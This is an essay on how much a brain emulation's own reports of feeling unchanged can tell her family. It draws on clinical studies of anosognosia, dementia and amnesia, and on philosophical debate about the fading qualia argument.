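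The comparison is too favourable to the teacher for two reasons. First, a paralysed arm is obvious, and nurses, doctors and relatives mention it daily, while a slightly shorter temper is easy to miss. Second, "I feel the same" is more like an answer to the general question than to the direct one. Half of the patients did not mention the arm when asked the general question after three days, so an answer that leaves it out has a ratio of only about 2. The teacher's daughter would learn more by asking her about particular things, such as whether the grandchildren's noise bothers her.

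The figures also leave out people who could not answer. Vocat and colleagues recruited only patients with right-hemisphere damage, because left-hemisphere strokes often disturb language. Right-hemisphere damage does seem to cause anosognosia more often, but part of the difference may arise because these patients can still say that nothing is wrong. The builders of an emulation would introduce a similar selection bias if they corrected errors until it talked sensibly.

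### Behaviour that contradicts the words

Some patients who deny their paralysis act as though they know about it. One may insist that she can walk but not try to leave her bed. Others admit the paralysis but try to get up. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* reports tests of 12 patients with anosognosia. Five showed implicit awareness, meaning that their movements took account of the paralysis they denied. Three showed emergent awareness, meaning that they became more aware of it when they tried to act. Lack of implicit awareness and lack of emergent awareness were associated with damage to different parts of the brain.

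Seven of the 29 New York patients showed particularly clearly that they had some awareness of their paralysis. When the examiner asked them to grab a hand with their left hand, they used the right one to pull the examiner's hand over to the limp left hand, or to lift the left hand towards the examiner's. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment in which Nardone and colleagues measured how quickly patients responded to a target while distracting words appeared. Patients with anosognosia were slower than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. The delay suggests that the words about paralysis meant something to them, although people who have spent days in a stroke ward might react to such words whether or not they applied them to themselves.

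Patients can reveal some of this knowledge when a doctor phrases the question differently. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found that patients who overrated their own walking could be more accurate when the examiner asked how well he himself would walk in their state. Awareness could also change when the examiner asked whether the arm was ever "naughty" instead of whether it was weak. Similarly, instead of asking whether her mother is still patient, the teacher's daughter could ask how a new classroom assistant with her mother's present temper would get on with a class of seven-year-olds.

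Implicit signs in an emulation would be useful evidence of a fault, but their absence would be little reassurance, because fewer than half of the patients in either study showed them. Spotting them also depends on knowing what to look for. The examiners knew that the arm was paralysed, so they could recognise a movement that made allowance for it. An observer of an emulation with an unknown fault might instead notice that the teacher says she loves having visitors but keeps arranging for them to come when she is busy. A section below covers measures that do not rely on speech or chance observations.

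### A patient who watched herself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that a woman with severe anosognosia regained awareness after watching a recording of herself. As Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe it, the recording showed her upper body, with both arms in view, while an examiner asked why she was in hospital and whether she could move her left arm. When he asked her to reach for his hand with her left hand, she used her right. She recognised her paralysis as soon as she had watched the recording, and the change was permanent. The only other change the researchers observed was that she reported a much lower mood. She later said that while she was unaware of her paralysis, she had kept hoping she could move.

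The film might have had this effect because she saw herself from outside, as she would see another person, and because she was not trying to move at the time. On the comparator account, she therefore had no fresh intention to move that could produce a false experience of movement.

One case could be a coincidence, since most patients recover anyway. But *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* mentions two more people who regained awareness after watching themselves, one 15 days after a stroke and the other 89 days after. Spontaneous recovery is less likely to explain the second case, because most patients who recover have done so by three months. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found that video and training on one's own errors were among the more promising treatments, but that results varied and some treatments helped only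 briefly or hardly at all.

An emulated person's family could try something similar by showing her a film of herself with the grandchildren next to a home video from before the scan. The old video would show her former manner, unaltered by the copying, and she could judge both recordings as an outsider. The comparison would not expose an error in the circuits she uses to judge, just as an old photograph would not reveal the shift in her sense of colour. A film of a bad-tempered afternoon is also easier to explain away than a film of a motionless arm, since she could say she had been tired or the children had behaved worse than usual.

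### Local damage and widespread error

Anosognosia is a good model for an emulation error only if the error resembles the brain damage that causes anosognosia. That damage is usually localized and often leaves other self-knowledge intact. None of the patients studied by Vocat and colleagues overrated what their healthy hand could do. The patients could also estimate roughly how many words they would produce in a minute, and their accuracy was unrelated to anosognosia. Patients who deny paralysis may accurately complain of back pain or a hernia, so their accuracy about these is weak evidence that they are right about the arm. Similarly, if the teacher is right that her simulated knees ache, her family should not conclude that she is right about her temper.

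The separation is not complete. Patients are often unaware of spatial neglect too, and the survey in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* suggests that they are unaware of neglect more often than of paralysis. Nurses also reported more confabulation in patients with anosognosia. Different forms of unawareness may share some brain mechanisms. According to Neuroscience News, an analysis of 267 brain injuries found separate networks for unawareness of blindness and of paralysis, along with a shared network centred on two areas that contribute to memory.

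An emulation would come closest to clinical anosognosia if it had a local fault. Suppose technicians tore several neighbouring sections of the preserved brain and the software could not match the cut fibres across the gap. The model would behave as if every fibre crossing the gap had been severed, and the effects on self-knowledge could resemble those of a stroke in the same place.

A local fault can lie in the brain's activity even when the wiring is intact. Before surgery for epilepsy, doctors sometimes anesthetize one hemisphere for a few minutes by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. Adair and colleagues used this procedure to produce anosognosia in four patients. Three became more aware of their paralysis when they tried to move the arm, and the fourth did so only after also seeing it fail to move. The injection had changed their brains' activity but not their wiring.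 A model with a perfect connectome could therefore show something similar if its settings made part of the right hemisphere less active than it should be.

Small, scattered tracing errors would break long connections more often than short ones. If the software leaves an average of one unrepaired break in every ten centimetres of fibre, about 99% of fibres one millimetre long will be intact, but only 37% of those ten centimetres long. Evenly spread errors could therefore cause the sort of long-range disconnection that Pacella and colleagues found in their stroke patients. Language needs long connections too, so a high rate of breaks would probably disturb speech and alert the builders. The worrying rate would be one that spared speech but impaired the emulated person's ability to revise beliefs about themselves. No one knows whether such a rate exists.

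A stroke is a poor model for emulation errors such as missing synapses scattered through the cortex or a brain-wide shortage of a neuromodulator. Loss of insight in dementia, covered in the next section, is a closer comparison. A stroke patient also keeps much that could correct her, including a healthy arm to compare with the affected one and mostly intact sight and reasoning. An emulation whose every circuit was slightly dulled would have no unaffected part to reveal the impairment. On the other hand, a mild error spread over the whole model might leave the monitoring of any particular ability mostly working, whereas a stroke can destroy it. The clinical evidence does not show which effect would be stronger.

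Coarse time steps have no counterpart in anosognosia either, unless they affect one region more than the others. This might happen if some circuits depended more than others on precise timing.

The analogy may also fail for recovery. Awareness returns after a stroke as swelling goes down, surviving circuits adapt and experience accumulates. A wrongly set parameter does not heal like swollen tissue, and an emulation could adapt only if its builders had included the processes by which synapses change with experience and let it run continuously. If they restored the teacher from the same saved file every morning, she would lose the previous day's experience and give the same mistaken answer each time. If she did run for months and began to say that she was less patient than she used to be, her family should not assume that she was getting worse. She might have been impatient from the start and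 only now be noticing it.

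## Personality change that the patient does not notice

A personality change is harder to see than a paralysed arm. It shows over months, in tactless remarks, neglected friends and indifference to people the patient used to love, and the patient may never notice it.

The best evidence comes from behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, often starting before 65. Patients become apathetic, impulsive, tactless or cold. Many can at first still remember things and hold a conversation, and doctors may mistake the disease for a psychiatric one. *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005) cites an earlier series in which seven of 12 patients saw a psychiatrist first. These patients are a worrying precedent for the teacher's daughter, because they recognise their families,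 speak fluently and sincerely claim a character they no longer have.

### Three ratings of one person

Researchers can't measure character directly, so they compare questionnaires. The patient rates her own current personality (*S*). An informant, usually a spouse or adult child, also rates her current personality (*N*), then fills in the same form to describe her before the illness (*B*).

The difference *N* − *B* is the informant's estimate of how much she has changed. Researchers treat *S* − *N*, the gap between her view of herself and the informant's, as a measure of lost self-awareness. The remaining difference, *S* − *B*, tells them how well her present self-description fits the person she used to be. The three are linked:

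*S* − *B* = (*S* − *N*) + (*N* − *B*)

Suppose a husband rates his wife 20 points more aloof than she was before she fell ill, and she rates herself 20 points less aloof than he now rates her. Then *S* − *B* is zero, and she is describing herself as she was before the illness.

In another design, the patient and the informant each rate the patient as she is now and as she was before the illness, and the researchers compare the two estimates of how much she has changed. In *Loss of “insight” into behavioral changes in ALS*, Temp, Kasper and colleagues (2021) counted a patient as having lost insight if her estimate of the change was more than 20 points (two standard deviations) below the informant's.

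### What patients with frontotemporal dementia report

Saxon, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, obtained both estimates of change for 15 patients with the behavioural variant. Their questionnaire covered apathy, disinhibition (acting on impulse or ignoring good manners) and executive problems, such as trouble with planning. The median estimates were far apart:

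| | Change reported by patients | Change reported by informants |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1 | 38 |
| Disinhibition | 0 | 19 |
| Executive problems | 8 | 41 |

Every informant reported an increase in apathy of at least 5 points. One patient reported an increase of 29 points, so not all the patients were unaware of the change. Saxon and colleagues also questioned eight people who had both this dementia and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement. These patients' estimates were closer to their informants', and the remaining gaps could have been due to chance, but eight people are too few to show that such patients keep more insight.

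Patients' ratings of how they are now go wrong in the same way. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates* (Rouse, Husain and colleagues, 2025), informants scored patients with the behavioural variant at an average of 3.0 out of 4 for loss of initiative, against 0.5 for healthy people, but the patients rated their own apathy no differently from how healthy people rated theirs. Healthy people's self-ratings correlated with informants' ratings at between 0.50 and 0.71. For the 21 patients who rated themselves, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25, which is low enough to be chance, so a doctor could have learned almost nothing about what a patient's family saw from her rating of her own motivation.

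Patients' answers are sometimes more informative than that. Schroeter, Pawelke and colleagues (2018), in *A Modified Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, compared 86 patients with 43 healthy people on a version of the questionnaire that Saxon and colleagues used. In a random pair of one patient and one healthy person, the patient's self-rating would show more problems about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Informants' ratings would show more problems for the patient 97% of the time.

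Those percentages give rough likelihood ratios if we assume that scores in both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread, and that the line between "normal" and "abnormal" lies halfway between the two groups' averages. A normal self-rating would then be about twice as likely from a healthy person as from a patient, and a normal rating from an informant about ten times as likely. The patients' scores were more widely spread, so the true ratios would differ somewhat. Only 28% of the patients had self-ratings on record, and people who can complete such a form may have more insight than those who can't. A ratio of two is better than the 1.19 in the teacher's illustrative example, but these patients had changed enough for specialist clinics to diagnose dementia. A smaller change would presumably be harder to detect from a person's answers.

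### Describing the person they used to be

A confused patient might tick boxes at random, and random ticks would also disagree with the informant. Rankin and colleagues could test this because they had all three ratings for 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Their questionnaire places social behaviour on two axes, from submissive to dominant and from cold to warm, and scores eight traits that combine them. Ten points is again one standard deviation in the general population. These are the averages for the six traits on which they judged that the frontotemporal patients' self-ratings fitted their former selves better than their present ones:

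| Trait | Change according to informant (*N* − *B*) | Self-rating against informant's rating now (*S* − *N*) | Self-rating against informant's rating before illness (*S* − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Outgoing | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Dominant | −16.0 | +8.9 | −7.1 |
| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Warm | −7.4 | +12.3 | +4.9 |

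On the first three traits, the patients' self-ratings closely matched their past personalities. Informants said that the patients had become about two standard deviations more aloof, yet the patients' own ratings were within a point or two of how informants remembered them before the change. Random answers would not produce this match, so the patients must have understood the questions and answered them from a coherent idea of themselves.

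The remaining rows are less clear-cut. The patients' ratings of their own dominance fell about midway between the informants' two descriptions, which may mean they had noticed part of the change. They also rated themselves as warmer and less cold-hearted than informants said they had ever been. An out-of-date self-image alone would not explain this, so they may also have flattered themselves a little. The healthy people tended to rate themselves slightly more harshly than their informants did. With 12 patients who differed widely from one another, the smaller figures in the table could easily be different in another group.

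The patients with Alzheimer's disease noticed some changes in themselves and missed others. Their informants said they had become less dominant, by as much as the frontotemporal patients had, and their self-ratings reflected nearly two-thirds of that fall. But they described themselves as no more submissive than before, while their informants reported a rise of almost 13 points. If this odd result is real, people can lose track of one part of their character while still following a closely related part.

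Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, found the same pattern for empathic concern, or feeling for people in difficulty. They asked people how well statements such as "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person" applied to them. Twenty-eight patients with the behavioural variant rated their own concern 5.8 points higher than their informants currently rated it. Sixteen patients with the semantic variant, which damages the temporal lobes and erodes knowledge of what words mean, rated theirs 7.7 points higher than their informants did. Healthy people rated theirs 0.8 points lower.

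Sollberger and colleagues compared the self-ratings of both patient groups with informants' descriptions of the patients before the illness, and found an average difference of only a quarter of a point. Individual patients varied by about six points in either direction, so any one patient might have described a self somewhat kinder or less kind than the one the family remembered. On average, though, the patients' self-ratings were as close to their informants' memory of them before the illness as healthy people's self-ratings were to their informants' memory of them five years earlier.

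### A self-image that stops updating

Rankin and colleagues propose that patients with frontotemporal dementia keep the image of themselves that they formed while they were still capable of self-awareness, and do not revise it despite new evidence. Healthy people do revise their self-image, so a man who loses his temper three times in a week begins to think of himself as irritable.

They also speculate about where the revision fails. On their account, areas in the parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the brain) register information about oneself, limbic areas weigh its emotional importance, and the prefrontal cortex uses it to catch errors. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages the limbic and prefrontal areas. Early Alzheimer's disease mainly affects the parietal areas, so those patients may have poorer information about themselves but still use some of it. Pacella and colleagues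 inferred a similar chain of failures from scans of stroke patients who denied being paralysed.

Sollberger and colleagues point out that people learn what they are like partly from how others respond to them, which requires them to understand what others think and feel. Someone who can no longer read the hurt on a friend's face is also less able to tell what the friend thinks of her. This would explain why the patients who have become least sympathetic are often the least aware of it.

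Brain scans partly support that idea. Among their 102 subjects, Sollberger and colleagues found that shrinkage near the tip of the right temporal lobe was associated both with low empathic concern and with overrating one's own empathic concern. This suggests that the mechanism that provides a character trait may overlap with the one that keeps track of it, as the work on paralysis suggested for movement. The evidence weakened when they controlled for each patient's diagnosis and how much the patient had changed. Only one region, lower in the right temporal lobe, was still associated with overrating, and only by a lenient statistical standard.

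Of all the clinical conditions, this one most resembles the situation of an altered emulation. A confabulating patient may describe a holiday that never took place, but a woman with frontotemporal dementia describes herself as she really was ten years ago. An altered emulation would do the same from the start, since all its beliefs about its own character would be the original's. On her first morning, the emulated teacher would not yet have had a chance to snap at a child or find a visit tedious, so she could only describe her original.

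For this reason her first answers prove very little, even with a written record to compare them with. Suppose the teacher completed a personality questionnaire a month before the scan, and her emulation gives nearly identical answers on its first day. If the frontotemporal patients had completed a questionnaire before and after they became ill, many of their answers would probably have matched too, even though their families saw a marked change in personality. A faithful emulation would match the old answers, but so would an altered one whose memory of her character was intact, so the likelihood ratio of a match would be close to 1. A match would rule out damage to her self-image but would be weak evidence that her character had survived.

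The family would learn more from the emulated teacher's later answers if she could still revise her beliefs. If her personality had changed, she would gradually notice that she avoided the grandchildren and begin to describe herself differently. If she could not revise her beliefs, she would keep giving the old description. A faithful emulation might also keep giving it, because it would still be true, so an unchanging self-description does not by itself show that her personality is the same.

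Her family could make this worse out of kindness. Relatives who have just got their mother back may laugh off a cruel remark or blame it on her strange situation, so she doesn't see the reactions that might have shown her she had changed.

The parallel is limited because these patients had lost more than their self-knowledge by the time they were studied. The patients Saxon and colleagues tested could name a median of 16 pictures out of 30, compared with 23 for healthy people, and were much worse at recognising emotions in faces. An emulation that named all 30 pictures and read faces perfectly might also be better at noticing changes in itself. Dementia also progresses slowly, and a sudden change would be easier to notice. The evidence from dementia shows that a person can change profoundly, keep an accurate description of their old character and believe that it still applies, but it does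 not show how many copying errors would have that effect.

### People who do know

Some people with serious brain damage update their self-image when their personality changes. The best-known is K.C., a Canadian who had a motorcycle accident in 1981. Afterwards he could not remember any event of his life or form new memories of events, and he had changed from outgoing to quiet and passive. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him on two occasions to rate how well a list of traits described him, his answers were consistent, and Rathbone et al. (2009) relate that they agreed with his mother's ratings of him. Tulving reported that the answers fitted the man K.C. had become, so K.C. had learned his new character without being able to remember anything he had done.

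Stanley Klein and colleagues described the opposite case in 2003. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, also rated herself consistently, but her ratings disagreed with what her family saw and matched her daughter's description of her before the disease. Like the frontotemporal patients, she was still describing her old self.

K.C.'s memory for events was worse than K.R.'s, so memory loss alone cannot explain why a self-image stops updating. People seem to store knowledge of their own traits separately from memories of particular days, and to be able to revise it without those memories. An emulation that had lost many of the teacher's memories through missed synapses might therefore still come to know what she was like. Alternatively, K.C. may have succeeded because he lived with his parents and heard his mother's opinion of him for years. That would be nearly as useful for an emulation,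 provided that her family told her the truth.

K.C. may also have been an exception. *Who Are You?* followed seven people with severe amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobes, the part of the brain that contains the hippocampus. The patients rated their own personalities five times over a year and gave stable answers, but these differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap narrowed when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been in the past, which suggests that some of the patients were describing an earlier self. Seven patients is a small sample, but it is stronger evidence than a single case.

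People with traumatic brain injury also vary in whether they notice changes in their personality. Clinicians often find that people with severe head injuries will admit to a weak leg or a poor memory, but not to the irritability or childishness that their relatives complain about. Others are painfully aware of having changed. In 1984 the psychologists Andy Tyerman and Michael Humphrey asked people with severe head injuries to rate their past and present selves, and most of the ratings were much worse for the present self. Many expected to be back to their old selves within a year. People can recognize that they have changed and still be wrong about whether the change will last.

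In ALS without dementia, patients' accounts usually come fairly close to their relatives'. Temp and colleagues questioned 83 people with ALS and their informants. Both reported some decline in the patients' behaviour since the illness began, even in groups whose behaviour doctors considered normal. By the 20-point standard, only those who also had frontotemporal dementia, just four patients, had lost insight into their disinhibition and executive problems. Patients without dementia whose families reported marked changes in behaviour had less insight than the others, but their loss of insight did not reach the threshold.

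Temp and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that patients with a higher verbal IQ tended to have less insight into their apathy and overall decline. The relation was modest, and it came from comparing patients' reports with those of informants, who could themselves have been mistaken. Still, it gives the teacher's daughter no reason to trust her mother's account of herself more because it is articulate.

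Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is the closest thing to a sudden, engineered change in a living brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that send steady pulses into a small region deep in the brain, which eases tremor and stiffness. The stimulation immediately changes activity in part of the brain but leaves memories and most of the circuits as they were. A wrongly set parameter in an emulation could have a similar effect.

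Many patients say that they have changed. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 patients, and a close relative of each, whether 44 of the patient's characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the treatment began. Twelve patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less extraverted, so patient and relative must have agreed on this in at least eight of the 17 pairs. Eleven patients and 14 relatives reported an increase in the patient's neuroticism.

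Patients and their relatives disagreed about agreeableness, the trait that covers kindness and trust. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable. Relatives tended to think the opposite, with seven reporting a decrease according to the main text and four according to the abstract. Agreeableness was the only one of the five traits on which patients and relatives differed by more than chance would readily produce. A family would probably mind a loss of kindness more than a loss of sociability, and in this study patients' reports were least reliable about that change.

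These figures probably overstate how many people had changed. Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as lower if the answers on it summed to anything below zero, so one "decreased" among eight questions about extraversion was enough. They also had no comparison group of untreated patients. The patients were looking back over a median of four years, during which their Parkinson's disease had advanced and doctors had probably cut their dopamine medication, as they usually do after this operation. Either could make a person more withdrawn. So many patients being willing to say they had changed is encouraging, but they were answering 44 specific questions about change, and fewer might have reported it in response to a general question.

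### How far to trust the informant

All these comparisons treat the informant as the one who is right. *The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening* (Pérez-Blanco, Nieto-Vieites and colleagues, 2025) cites a review finding that 72% of studies of awareness in cognitive decline rely on the gap between subject and informant, assuming that the informant is accurate. *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* acknowledges that a caregiver's relationship with the patient can affect their ratings, but still treats informants as the most valid source on personality in dementia. That is sensible where patients have lost insight, but an informant's ratings are still not an objective measure of the patient's personality.

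The formula from earlier can give a false result when the caregiver's rating is biased. Suppose a woman has not changed at all, but her husband is so exhausted from looking after her that he now rates her 20 points colder than she is. He remembers her as she was, so *B* is correct, and so is her own rating, *S*. Comparing the ratings will then give a change of 20 points, a 20-point gap in self-awareness, and a self-description that fits the past exactly. A patient with a frozen self-image would have the same results.

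There is good evidence against this reading in frontotemporal dementia. Most of the patients in these studies had visible shrinkage of the frontal or temporal lobes, and they did badly on tests that don't depend on a relative's opinion. Burden alone also doesn't produce the pattern. Relatives of people with ALS are exhausted too, yet their ratings were reasonably close to the patients' when there was no dementia. But each of these checks relies on knowledge of the disease. The teacher's family would have no scan showing which part of her model was faulty, so if she and her daughter disagreed, they could not tell from the ratings alone which of the two was wrong.

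A further weakness is that informants rate the "before" from memory, often years later. People whose relatives have become difficult may idealise the past and so overestimate the change. Oltmanns and colleagues found that even observers' memories of change were a poor match for changes in ratings made at the time. Informants may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, point out that informants who are asked about a patient's lifelong traits often describe the patient before the illness, while patients may rate themselves as they feel now. In 79 pairs of patients and caregivers, more than half of them affected by dementia, agreement on four of the Big Five traits was between 0.40 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

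For an emulation the gap could be even longer, because decades might pass between the scan and the first run. A daughter who was forty when her mother died might be seventy when she heard the emulation speak, and she would be comparing it with memories that grief and retelling had reshaped. She could avoid most of this distortion by rating her mother's character while her mother was alive and saving the ratings. They would still reflect her opinions, but they would not change over time.

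The speed of the change also affects how informants rate it. Rouse and colleagues note that caregivers may exaggerate new behaviour at first, when it is startling and distressing, and underrate it once they are used to it. An emulated person's family would probably go through both stages quickly. In the first week everything about her would seem strange, including habits she had always had. A year later they might no longer notice that she never asked about the children. Their ratings would therefore overstate the change at first and understate it later.

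One way to detect a biased informant is to ask about traits that should not have changed. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* describes the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, on which relatives rate a patient before and after brain damage. The instructions tell relatives to describe behaviour regardless of what they believe caused it. Twenty-six of the 30 scales cover characteristics that often change after damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, such as emotional control and insight. The other four cover frugality, vanity, manipulativeness and a hard-driving temperament, which do not usually change with brain damage. A relative who reports that the patient has also become vainer and stingier may be expressing a general resentment. Such control questions would be harder to write for an emulation, because copying errors could affect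 any trait and nobody yet knows which traits would stay the same.

Informants can miss changes as well as imagine them. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues followed 175 people in Spain, aged 50 or over and without measurable impairment at the start, for between 17 and 76 months. Some had complained of forgetfulness that their informants did not notice, and the others had informants who agreed with them. The first group was more likely to decline, and they may have been detecting a change too slight for anyone else to see. Their complaints were about memory, not character, and a person may well find it easier to notice forgetting a name than becoming less affectionate. But if the emulated teacher says that something about her is different and her family can see nothing wrong, they have reason to ask her more about it before they reassure her.

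## Reports from a copy that works exactly like the original

Every misleading emulation considered so far works differently from the original. It has lost synapses, or its dopamine is wrong, or it can no longer notice its own lapses. Suppose instead that the engineers make no mistakes, and each of the teacher's model neurons does exactly what the living one would have done. She then keeps her temper, her memories and her ability to notice changes. Her daughter might still worry that the model produces all the right words without feeling anything, or that it feels something unlike what her mother felt. A better scan would not remove this worry, because the copy already has no errors.

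### Why the likelihood ratio is exactly 1

A functional copy is a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the original's, whatever they are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defines the idea more strictly. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each component can take, and how the next states and the output depend on the input and earlier states. Two systems are functional copies if they fit the same description and are in corresponding states. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects that a neuron-by-neuron description would be.

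Such a list determines how the system will answer any question, and it does not mention experience. A functional copy that has experience and one that lacks it will therefore give the same answer:

*P*("I feel the same" | functional copy with experience) = *P*("I feel the same" | functional copy without experience)

If a copy works exactly like the original, both are equally likely to give any particular report, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the report is no evidence about which of them is speaking. If neurons fire partly at random, the two may answer in different words, but each answer is still equally probable from both. Cleverer or repeated questions would not help, because a person's replies about passwords, tone of voice and tears at a funeral all depend on the functional organisation that the original and the copy share.

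In practice the daughter would not know whether the emulation was a functional copy, so she would have to consider three possibilities together. Suppose she starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and that 95% of functional copies and 80% of the others would say "I feel the same":

| | Before the report | After "I feel the same" |
|---|---|---|
| Works identically and has experience | 40% | 43% |
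| Works identically and lacks experience | 10% | 11% |
| Works differently | 50% | 46% |

The report makes it slightly more likely that the emulation works identically, but the odds between the top two rows remain four to one.

Someone could object that an identical copy without experience is impossible. Some dualists, who hold that the mind is more than physical, believe that experience influences what neurons do, so a model without experience would eventually behave differently from the original. Others suspect that no computer could reproduce what a neuron does. Chalmers replies that a silicon functional copy would then be impossible, and the question of its experience would not arise. If either group is right, the teacher's emulation works differently from her brain, and her report has only the modest value of a report from an altered emulation.

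If functional copies are possible, anyone who believes that the copies have experience needs a reason other than the copies' own reports. Chalmers offers two arguments that they do, and both depend on how wrong a person can be about their own experience.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers defends what he calls the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional copy of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience as that system. He accepts that we can coherently imagine a copy without experience. He argues only that, given the laws of nature, there are probably no such copies. In his fading qualia argument, he assumes the opposite and shows that it leads to something hard to believe:

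1. Suppose that a silicon functional copy of a conscious person has no experience.
2. There could then be a series of beings between the person and the copy. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job, then another, until no neurons remain. The organisation never changes, so every being in the series behaves and speaks as the person would.
3. Since the person has experience and the copy has none, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
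4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step. One neuron would then make the difference between rich experience and none, and surgeons could switch a person's experience on and off by swapping that neuron. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of this kind.
5. If experience fades, some being in the middle of the series has faint experience and sincerely describes it as vivid.
6. A conscious, rational being whose mind is working normally could hardly be so wrong about its own experience.
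7. So experience neither vanishes nor fades, and the silicon copy has it after all.

Chalmers imagines the being in the middle, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. Joe's mind works just as the original person's does, so he believes what he says, at least if having a belief depends on how one's mind works.

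Chalmers considers whether Joe could avoid this mistake in a way the philosopher John Searle describes. Searle imagines a patient who realises, as the chips go in, that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could form this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. The patient would have to gain a new belief without any change in how his brain works.

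Most of the dispute is about step 6. Chalmers bases it on the ordinary observation that conscious beings can generally judge their experience correctly when they are neither distracted nor irrational. When experience fades in everyday life, as when someone falls asleep, their abilities fade too, and they do not go on believing that they are wide awake. Blind patients with Anton's syndrome believe they can see, but Chalmers answers that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, so they might believe anything. Joe, by contrast, reasons as well as anyone, shows no sign of confabulation, and has cognitive mechanisms that work as well as the original's.

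This answer makes the patients sound more generally confused than many of them are, since people who deny one impairment can be accurate about much else. Chalmers can still say that such a patient has a fault and Joe has none. But *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks it natural to say that Joe does have a fault, since the process by which he examines his experience gives completely wrong results. Joe counts as healthy only if health depends on functional organisation alone, and Block objects that this assumes part of what Chalmers is trying to prove.

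### How wrong can a healthy person be?

Even healthy people disagree about how much they experience at once, which is a reason to doubt step 6. Some say they are always aware of a wide, detailed visual scene, the hum of the room and the feel of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. The disagreement might be partly about words, or people's experiences might really differ that much. If neither fully explains it, many sane adults are badly wrong about what they experience all day.

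Chalmers could best reply that these mistakes concern things at the edges of attention, which are hard to check because attending to one's shoes may create the feeling one was looking for. Joe, by contrast, is wrong about a headache that he is attending to and complaining about. He could also never discover his mistake, whereas someone who is wrong about the feel of their shoes could. The comparison shows that healthy people can make large errors of introspection (judging one's own current mental states), but not that they can make errors as large as Joe's.

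In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that Chalmers is addressing people who doubt that a full silicon copy is conscious, even though the copy says that it is. They already think that a system can have the right organisation and still be wrong when it reports experience. Yet Chalmers needs them to trust the reports of Joe, the partly silicon person in his thought experiment, who also has the right organisation. They could extend their trust in ordinary people to Joe, or extend their distrust of the copy to him, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer one to the other. He sets aside his view, defended elsewhere, that introspection is generally unreliable.

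A defender of Chalmers could point out that the two ends of the series are not equally well supported. We have long experience of conscious people being roughly right about their headaches, whereas the unconscious copy is only supposed for the sake of argument. Treating everyone in the series as conscious and accurate is also simpler, and Schwitzgebel grants that it is in some respects more elegant. He replies that the doubters suspect nature is inelegant in just this way. He still accepts a conclusion similar to Chalmers's, but because he thinks that, among all the intelligent species that probably exist, humans are unlikely to be among a lucky few built from the right material for consciousness.

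Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to resist the argument without saying that Joe is wrong about his experience. He asks the reader to suppose, in line with some biological theories, that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain. As the surgeons work, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing containing it is still a brain. There need be no exact number of neurons at which it stops being one, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. Halfway along, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or no experience, and he never definitely has a faint one. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it depicts Aristotle throughout.

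Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, experience would have to vanish at a single step, which Mogensen argues is less strange than it sounds. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes never get paler. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience could degrade while the experience went on presenting bright uniforms until it vanished.

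Mogensen needs another assumption for the case where surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. It seems Joe should then lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache, and so be definitely conscious but wrong about seeing. Mogensen avoids this by adopting holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On that view, vision cannot disappear by itself while the overall pattern remains intact.

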